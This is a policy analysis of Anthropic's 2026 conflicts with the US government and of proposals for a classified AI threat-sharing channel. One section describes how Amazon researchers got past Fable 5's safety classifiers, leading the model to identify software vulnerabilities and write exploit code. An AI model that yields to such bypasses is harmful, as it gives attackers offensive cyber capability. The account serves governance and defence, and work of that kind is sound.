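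### Two limits on the use of Claude

Until late 2025 Anthropic got on well with its government customers. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon's security agency had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with officials and other companies to fix this, and the court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

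That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

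Amodei negotiated for Anthropic with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. From 4 December to 4 March, they exchanged emails containing detailed arguments and draft contract language. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

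Both sides were also arguing in public. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" wording. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. In their emails, he and Michael complained about the "noise".

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. He called their concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, and designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to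 supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 pm that Friday, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the Pentagon. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

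### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, the government first argued that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude after the Pentagon installed it. It later dropped most of that argument and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation and was only describing what its product could safely do.

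On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing. The Pentagon was still free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April it declined to suspend the designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his powers under the 2018 law or the Constitution, so the two courts disagree about more than the wording of the two laws.

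On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the company the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

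### The contacts that survived

Immediately after the ban, while Anthropic's lawyers were preparing to sue, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here". The California court took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. It might also mean that the people negotiating the contract were not aligned with Hegseth, or that they saw the designation as a way to get better terms.

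Anthropic's testing agreement with CAISI also continued, and the company's engineers kept working at the NSA. This work involved testing and using models, which did not require anyone to settle the argument over surveillance and weapons.

The political contact took longer to recover, and it recovered mainly because of Mythos. Axios reported that Wiles did not normally handle day-to-day AI policy, but she was receptive to Bessent's fears for the banks and helped reopen communication with the company. She and Bessent met Amodei on 17 April. One person told Axios that the dispute had "got elevated to Susie to hear Dario out" (*Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

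Both sides called the spring meetings productive, and the meetings led to the discussions behind Executive Order 14409. The government did not withdraw the designation, however, and continued to defend it in court. Wiles and Bessent could give Anthropic a hearing on Mythos, but Hegseth did not change his position on the contract.

### How Amazon's warning reached the Treasury

The recent goodwill was already fading before the second dispute. Anthropic had first given Mythos to 12 partners and then, in consultation with security agencies, to about 40 more companies. It later sent the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, which officials approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

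One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The administration threatened export controls over it in late May or early June. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off access quickly when asked and that the threat was unnecessary. The Post reported that the NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

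That release came on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. The company had told the government about the launch several times. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a source close to Anthropic said officials did not object, while the company itself said they had explicitly approved. A written reply from one responsible office would have settled whether officials had approved the launch or only not objected to it.

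Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. But Trump had signed the order only a week before the launch, and the agencies had until August to design the testing process. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department stepped in before that process could have started, although the order gave the department only a consultative role.

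Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its launch. Its researchers promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call he had scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models, which makes it less clear that he wanted action against Fable 5 in particular.

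White House staff sent Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury, even though CAISI, an office in the Commerce Department, had an agreement to test Anthropic's models. At least five other companies contacted various senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### Friday 12 June

Most of the information about what happened next comes from anonymous officials and people close to Anthropic. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) describes the calls in the most detail, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the exact time of the letter.

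| Eastern time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Wiles, Cairncross and other officials meet, with Bessent joining remotely | Politico |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Amodei | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Anthropic source, in Axios |
| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone to senior officials | Person close to Anthropic, in Politico |
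| 5:21 pm | The export-control letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

A senior White House official said the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic said there was no begging or asking, just a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Both accounts of the timing can be right. A deadline set at 1 pm would have expired at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later, which leaves plenty of time for Amodei's three calls with officials.

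The two sides disagree about the tone and content of those calls. Officials said they urged Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them to fix it, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei asked for more time and information but did not agree to take the model down. Officials also said he had been hard to reach because he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". The person close to the company said that the delay was at most 75 minutes and that Anthropic offered other executives in the meantime.

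Politico lists Bessent, Cairncross, Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler among the officials on the calls with Anthropic. Kessler runs the export control bureau, the part of the Commerce Department that restricts companies. Politico's account doesn't mention anyone from CAISI, the part of the department that tests companies' models. The White House did have the NSA check Amazon's findings, and officials felt that this gave them "proof".

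Lutnick's letter required a licence to send either model abroad or give any foreign national access to it, including Anthropic's own employees. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone. When Amodei realised this and called Lutnick back that night, Lutnick confirmed that the goal was to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

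Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not written the underlying powers for models that people use over the internet. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but complied.

### How serious the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could produce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

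Anthropic distinguishes between a narrow jailbreak, which gets a model to do one forbidden thing, and a universal one, which gets it to do a whole class of them. Fable 5's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic thought Amazon had bypassed the classifiers only for requests within this margin. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask.

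Anthropic and the officials judged the jailbreak by different standards. Anthropic asked whether it gave an attacker anything that other models did not. The officials thought any hole in the safeguards mattered more on Fable 5 than on a weaker model, because of the capabilities it might expose. They had heard the company warn for months about what Mythos could do, and then assure them that Fable 5's safeguards would contain it. One official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set.

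Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the particular answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that nobody could have extended the technique to get more dangerous ones. The NSA has not published its assessment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it found something Anthropic missed. *Your Cheat Sheet to Anthropic's White House Drama* (2026) reports that dozens of people in AI and cybersecurity, including specialists at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. The signers argued that the order took a useful tool away from defenders.

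The order may also have had reasons other than the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could repair a classifier, but it could do little about the suspicion or the government's defences.

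### Nineteen days offline

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The Commerce Department was due to meet three of them, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, on Monday. The company also had meetings scheduled with the CIA and with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. By Tuesday those talks had ended with the controls still in place.

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, became more prominent as the talks grew more technical. He had spoken to Lutnick and Cairncross several times over the first weekend. One of Axios' sources said he could go line by line with government specialists through how the models behaved under stress. The same source said Amodei never stepped aside.

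CAISI now had a central role. A US official said that Anthropic wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and made it do more. ONCD, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, also took part. One source thought the government had brought in far more agencies than a single technical problem needed.

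The final fix was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is compatible with the official's account, since a very strong safeguard can still have a flaw that testers want fixed, but it makes the shutdown harder to justify.

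Lutnick restored access in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

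In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The CAISI agreements carry no stated penalty, so the promises in them are more voluntary than these.

Anthropic published a longer list of its own:

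- early access for government testers to major new models and their safeguards, with company staff working alongside them
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- threat intelligence reports before publication
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- a team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock.

The last item fills a gap in the company's advertised liaison posts, none of which mentioned duty outside office hours. Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" but did not say which office that meant.

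The company also began drafting a common scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how much the attacker gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could discover the method. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. If officials had also accepted such a scale in advance, it would at least have shown which of the four measures they and Anthropic disagreed about.

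### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Before the launch, it showed the government its plans and what the model could do. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's first concession to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release instead of the open launch OpenAI had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

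OpenAI worked out the delay with ONCD and the White House science office, according to a Politico report cited in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Accounts differ on how much control those offices had. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' names with the government, while PYMNTS wrote that the White House approved the partners. OpenAI held technical discussions with officials every day but didn't know what they were telling Anthropic, so neither company could use the other's case to learn what would satisfy the testers.

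This channel appeared to work much better. The delay was about 12 days, nobody lost a product they were already using, and the two sides kept their argument largely private. Timing explains part of the difference, since it is easier to postpone a launch than to recall a model. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a competitor's models offline, which the Center for American Progress argues was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI said the reviews were not sustainable, so its cooperation is poor evidence that it thought them reasonable.

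### Would a better contact have helped?

In the Pentagon dispute, the two sides understood each other well. They had exchanged arguments and contract language for almost three months, and Hegseth could state Anthropic's concerns and call them understandable. He didn't want any supplier to limit lawful military use, and Anthropic wanted two such limits. The emails suggest that Michael and Amodei had already tried to find wording both sides could sign, though a more skilled go-between might have found it.

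A contact with more authority could still have changed the outcome. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon replace Claude, which would have given Hegseth a supplier without restrictions and spared Anthropic the designation. But someone had to persuade Hegseth and Trump to accept the offer, and Michael was either unable or unwilling to do so.

The June dispute looks more like a failure of communication. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages", and Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Both descriptions are convenient, because the first blames Anthropic's manner and the second implies that officials would have agreed with the company if they had understood the facts. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) more persuasively calls the dispute a "pickup game", in which government and industry made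 up the rules as they went along without a shared set of facts.

If the White House had sent Jassy to CAISI, CAISI's testers could have tried Amazon's prompts on both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, and told both sides the difference by Friday. The testers would probably still have asked for a repair, since they later rejected Anthropic's first attempts. But both sides would have started from a test result that everyone had seen, and Anthropic would have known what it had to fix.

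It might not have kept Fable 5 online. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent had led to a repair in one business day, but Anthropic's new classifier took more than two weeks to satisfy the government. An official who believed the jailbreak was dangerous would not have wanted the model in public use for that long. The NSA's earlier push for export controls and the quarrel over who had access to Mythos suggest that some officials had lost confidence in Anthropic before Amazon called.

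The route the warning took may also make companies less willing to send another. Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched" on Anthropic, Herrera and Nolan reported. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that the order could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models (Nolan 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*). Separating the officials who receive such reports from those who impose export controls would reduce that risk, but that separation would have been hard to maintain on 12 June, when the same cabinet members were doing both.

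Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department recovered. On 1 September Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", according to Axios' *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration* (2026). Brown's larger role had probably helped, but Lutnick's stated reason was that the company had "done what we asked". The Pentagon's 180-day period for removing Claude was due to end on 2 September.

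## Plans for a standing classified channel

On 12 June 2026 officials told Anthropic to take down its two newest models but gave it no details of the threat, according to a person close to the company. If the details were secret, officials may have had no quick way to share them. Hersman, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency before joining the research centre GovAI, argues that the government and developers need a standing two-way classified channel.

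AI developers and intelligence agencies usually each hold only part of the evidence. A developer can see what people ask its models, how the models answer and which accounts behave alike, but it seldom knows who is behind an account. An agency may know that a foreign military unit is studying a particular make of pump controller, but it cannot see the unit's conversations with a chatbot. If someone asks Claude a long series of questions about that controller, Anthropic may assume the user is an engineer, and the agency may never learn of the questions.

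Intelligence could also help a company decide which safeguards to relax. For example, if officials knew that foreign weapons programmes get stuck on one laboratory step and manage the rest from textbooks, they could tell the company, which could then guard that step closely and stop refusing students' questions about the others.

A classified channel is for information that is too sensitive to share openly but can still be shared with some companies. Some useful advice needs no secrecy. As CSET points out, agencies can pass on what they have learned from running secure facilities. Other information may be too sensitive for any company because sharing it would expose an intelligence source.

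### Anthropic's request of March 2025

The NSA was already offering some companies this kind of help in 2024. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies in about four years, and that September the center's director told The Washington Times (2024) that she was forming a smaller number of partnerships with key AI companies. The NSA would tell them what it knew about states that attacked AI systems or tried to misuse them. But the NSA picked its partners, so other developers could not count on the same help.

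On 6 March, in its advice to the White House on the coming AI Action Plan, Anthropic (2025) asked for more regular classified and unclassified channels between American developers and the intelligence agencies, similar to the ISACs in other industries. The channels would carry ordinary cyber intelligence and anything either side noticed about the misuse of models, especially by foreign actors. Anthropic also wanted faster security clearances for industry staff, and it wanted developers to help the agencies and their partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) monitor adversaries' AI capabilities.

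Its main argument was that theft could undermine American export controls. The controls deny some countries the chips they would need to train the best models, but a thief who copied a finished model would get the benefit of those chips anyway.

Anthropic's security proposals named no agency to run the channels and set no limits on what officials could do with a company's reports. Anthropic wanted the Commerce Department to keep the AI Safety Institute for testing, so a developer would have had one contact for tests and another for threats. In the same submission, it asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Fifteen months later, the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's own models offline, which made the lack of limits on officials look more serious.

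### Where the contact would sit

The cheapest proposal, from CSET, is to make the Frontier Model Forum the security agencies' point of contact. An official could then warn six companies at one meeting. But xAI is not a member, and the Forum would need cleared staff and an approved room before it could hold classified information.

CSET mentions a more ambitious option, an ISAC for AI, which the Action Plan also proposed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* treats that centre and the Treasury's clearinghouse as signs that the administration is building a long-term system for coordinating on AI-related cyber risk. Neither would give a company much help with concerns about a pathogen.

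CSET also suggests that CAISI or the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive sensitive reports and pass them to an agency that can act on them. The bureau enforces the kind of controls that shut down Fable 5, so developers would probably now be wary of sharing such reports with it.

In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Egan, Michaels and Withers propose making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks. They argue that information about a new capability is useful only if officials can interpret it, and that CAISI has technical staff and good relations with the developers. Other agencies would keep their own specialists. The White House science office and the National Security Council would jointly lead a working group to connect them, modelled on the Cyber Response Group, which has met regularly since 2016, not only during crises.

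This plan depends on money. Egan and colleagues wanted $59.2 million a year for CAISI, about four times what it had. In its budget request for 2025, NIST offered salaries of at most $164,000 for AI evaluation work, while OpenAI was advertising up to $370,000 plus equity for a post on its evaluation team. CAISI would also need intelligence agencies to trust it with their secrets, which a title would not guarantee.

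*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks. The memo argues that ODNI, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, is the natural place to collect classified threat intelligence. CAISI would contribute what it learns from developers and outside testers. ODNI would combine this with the classified intelligence and send warnings to companies and to agencies such as CISA, at whatever level of classification each could receive.

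A developer could then keep calling CAISI, the office it already knows, but CAISI would have to pass any question about classified information to ODNI and relay the answer. Rosen and Covino also propose that ODNI develop indicators that frontier capabilities are nearing dangerous levels, and tie them to planned responses such as stronger export controls. They are thinking mainly of adversaries' AI, but an American developer might reasonably ask whether its own report could trigger a response.

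Hersman thinks no existing structure has the legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff for the job. In July 2026 she proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, a partnership between agencies and frontier companies. It would start with biology, because cyber defenders already have better-developed ways to share information. She cites a study finding that by 2025 frontier models were outperforming 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark, though the benchmark measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

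Hersman leaves open which department would house the centre. She models its oversight and legal powers on the National Counterterrorism Center, which is part of ODNI, so her plan could end up in the same agency as Rosen and Covino's.

### How the fusion centre would work

Companies would send the centre only information relevant to a threat. Hersman lists patterns of suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and the model's answers, findings about what a model can do, and evidence of foreign targeting. Companies would withhold their trade secrets and any logs that identify users. They could also ask whether publishing particular research would help an attacker. The government would contribute intelligence on who is seeking dangerous capabilities and how, and would use secret information to test models.

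Hersman expects clearances for company staff to remain slow and few. The centre would therefore have a core of cleared experts, and officials would give one-time briefings to people who needed to hear about a particular case. Most employees would depend on the text below the "tear line" in intelligence reports, which leaves out the most sensitive details so that people with less access can read it.

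Above the line, for instance, a report might say that a source inside a named laboratory has seen its staff using American chatbots to solve a certain problem. Below the line, it might say only that foreign users are asking about that problem, and give the order of their questions. The agencies would also lower the classification of reports after set periods, since a year-old warning may no longer reveal much.

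Companies would share the cost of the centre and lend it staff, in some cases while still paying their salaries. The Pentagon and other agencies would send liaison officers. An engineer on loan from OpenAI would know whom to call at the company when a warning came in. That engineer would also read intelligence that could help OpenAI commercially, so the centre would need rules on what information staff may take back to their companies.

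Hersman wants a firewall to stop officials from using threat reports to punish anyone through regulation or law enforcement. She would add safe-harbour rules to protect companies from liability if they report in good faith. The centre would stay out of domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection, and companies would help govern it.

In June, a warning from Amazon ended with a competitor's product offline, which is a good argument for a firewall. But a firewall that is too broad would let a company report its own negligence and then claim that nobody could act on it. One answer is to protect only the report, so a regulator that learned of the same failure from a customer or its own tests could still act.

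A firewall also needs a firmer basis than a presidential memorandum. Trump ended the contact role in Biden's memorandum with a single sentence, and a later president could just as easily remove a firewall created by memorandum.

### A suspected biological case

Suppose an analyst at Anthropic notices questions from eleven accounts about producing a dangerous pathogen. Each account sends only a small part of the question, and no single conversation looks alarming. Under Hersman's plan, the case might go as follows.

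1. The analyst sends the centre the order of the questions, the model's answers and the times of day, without names or payment details.
2. An intelligence officer at the centre finds that a foreign laboratory has recently had trouble with the same step.
3. Scientists with clearances judge how much the model's answers would have helped.
4. The centre briefs one Anthropic employee in a secure room.
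5. It sends every participating company a tear-line version, which describes the sequence of questions but not the laboratory or the source.
6. Anthropic bans the accounts and adjusts its classifier. OpenAI searches for the same sequence and finds three more accounts.

The engineers who adjust the classifier need only the tear-line version. Without the centre, Anthropic might still have banned the eleven accounts, but it would not have known that the same people were using ChatGPT.

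The two sides could still disagree about what to do. Intelligence officers might want Anthropic to leave the accounts open for a few weeks so they could learn more about the laboratory. Hersman would keep the centre out of such collection, but the CIA could ask Anthropic directly. Anthropic would then have to weigh the value of watching the accounts against the chance that the laboratory gets something dangerous from the model in the meantime.

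Suppose the intelligence matches nothing and one of the accounts seems to belong to someone in Ohio. The FBI would want a name, which the centre does not have. If officials took a firewall against any use in law enforcement literally, the FBI could not use the report, and the firewall would protect a possible murderer as well as the company.

Congress dealt with a similar problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Hersman cites as a precedent for safe harbours. As passed, the law generally stops agencies from using information a company shares to regulate its lawful activities, but lets them use it to prevent a specific threat of death or serious harm. A firewall for AI reports could make the same distinction. An AI company would still need its own threshold for calling the police, as OpenAI found after Tumbler Ridge.

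### Foreign staff and export law

Probably fewer than half of OpenAI's researchers could get a clearance, because the "U.S. persons" in Mulligan's estimate may include permanent residents, who are generally ineligible, as well as citizens. If a company had 1,000 researchers and the government cleared 20 of them, a secret warning would reach 2% of the people who might need to act on it.

Rosen and Covino propose reducing the shortage on the government's side with a National AI Reserve Corps of outside experts. Officials would vet and clear members in advance, then call them up as temporary government employees in a crisis. This would give agencies more people who understand frontier models, but it would not help a company whose best biologist is a foreign national.

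Export law can discourage even an honest report. Non-proliferation rules forbid sharing information that could help someone build certain weapons, and Hersman warns that a lab may face civil and criminal penalties for passing on a controlled finding. Its lawyers may decide that it is safer not to report. Egan and colleagues cite a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer against working with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation.

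The risk may be greatest inside the company. Under the rule that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June, an American biologist might be allowed to discuss a test result with CAISI but not with a foreign colleague.

Hersman's centre would help by settling who may receive such findings and how to send them. She accepts that some of the export rules may need new legislation. She would build links with Britain and other allies gradually, because negotiating a fully joint centre would take too long.

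### Antitrust law

Hersman proposes that companies send anonymised data to the centre instead of to one another, to reduce the antitrust risk of sharing. She cites a 2014 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department as a precedent for sharing information without antitrust trouble. But anonymity is hard to preserve with so few developers. If a report describes a dangerous ability in an unnamed new model and only one company has just released a model, readers will know whose it is.

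The companies gained another reason for caution on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The lawsuit concerns the pace of development, so it has little bearing on whether companies may share threat reports. But a meeting about a threat could easily turn to delaying a release, and plaintiffs' lawyers would then seek the minutes as evidence.

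Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the question in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance like the 2014 statement would probably be enough for a channel that carried only threat reports. An agreement among competitors to hold back a dangerous model would be much harder to defend without an exemption.

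### Users' privacy

Hersman describes a governing body made up of companies and government, so the people whose conversations might pass through the channel would have no seat on it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

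Hersman's rule against sending identifiable logs would help less than it appears, because she would let companies send high-risk prompts, and people often put their names, employers or illnesses into prompts. Many innocent people could also be flagged. A company that flagged one in a million of its 500 million users would send the centre 500 people's conversations, probably including many from students, novelists and vaccine researchers.

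American law generally bars a communications provider from voluntarily giving the government the contents of a user's messages, with exceptions such as emergencies involving danger of death or serious injury. It is less clear how far that law covers conversations with a chatbot. Hersman wants written oversight rules and legal protection for information about Americans, again on the model of the counterterrorism centre. Anthropic would have particular reason to insist on them, because it lost its Pentagon business partly for refusing to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

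### Intelligence agencies or a civilian office

The case for putting the contact in an intelligence agency is mainly practical. The agencies already have the secrets, the cleared staff and the secure computers, while a civilian office would have to borrow or build them. The NSA also has years of experience with private firms through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the office formerly called the AI Security Center, according to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*. But that office's stated mission covers national security systems and defence contractors, so a developer with no Pentagon work has a weaker claim on its attention.

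The argument for a civilian office is that the NSA has other interests in the companies. It evaluates their models and reportedly also uses them for offensive operations. If a developer tells the NSA that a new model can break into a common type of router, the agency might help the manufacturer fix it, or it might prefer to keep the weakness secret for its own use.

The government can also use intelligence as a bargaining tool. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes how officials use lucrative contracts and threat intelligence together to influence the companies that build frontier models, because the government can't build them itself. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might worry about losing threat warnings as well as contracts.

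A civilian office can talk to a developer's foreign staff and publish more of what it learns. CSET warns that excessive government secrecy could cause mistrust abroad and prevent civil society from responding to new capabilities. It also acknowledges that the government may want to keep some capabilities secret while it prepares.

However, CAISI would not be a neutral choice because it shares a department with the officials who impose export controls. It also has little money for more work. Rosen and Covino wanted Congress to give it at least $84 million a year.

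Rosen and Covino's division of labour looks the most workable, because developers keep a technical contact and secrets stay with people equipped to handle them. It would still need Hersman's firewall, which would have to cover the rest of the Commerce Department as well as the NSA.

### What agencies have done since June

The security partnerships Trump ordered in June were due by 3 October, and Hersman hoped agencies would use them to set up her centre. But the White House said only what the partnerships "may include" and did not require a public report, so agencies could arguably meet the deadline with a few private briefings.

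They have said little in public about the results. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said there were "a lot of conversations happening amongst industry", especially with frontier developers, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies. Much of what he said was about the NSA's wish to use their models. Parts of the agency had temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute.

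In September, officials also issued an advisory about "malicious distillation" by AI companies based in China (linked in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). A public advisory can reach small developers and foreign staff, but it cannot include the secrets that a classified channel is meant to carry.

Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring people from American intelligence to help them resist espionage by foreign states. A former CIA officer can explain how a foreign service recruits an employee. But former officers cannot share the classified information they learned in government, and they do not automatically receive new classified information after they leave.

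On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were "actively targeting their models, research, and people". This is the clearest public confirmation that some kind of partnership exists. As Lotz quotes the statement, the NSA did not name the companies or explain what it shares with them.

The NSA's statement also appeared to be a reply to reports that the agency was considering sweeping restrictions on cryptography research and that AI companies had paused such research under pressure from the agency, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The NSA denied slowing down technology but, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's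 secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's dealings with the companies to "a secret regulatory regime".

If the reports are right, the NSA, which warns developers about spies, has also been pressing them to restrict their research. Hersman's firewall would only partly address this, because officials barred from using a report to punish a company could still ask it for a favour. A company that relies on the NSA for warnings would find such a request hard to refuse.

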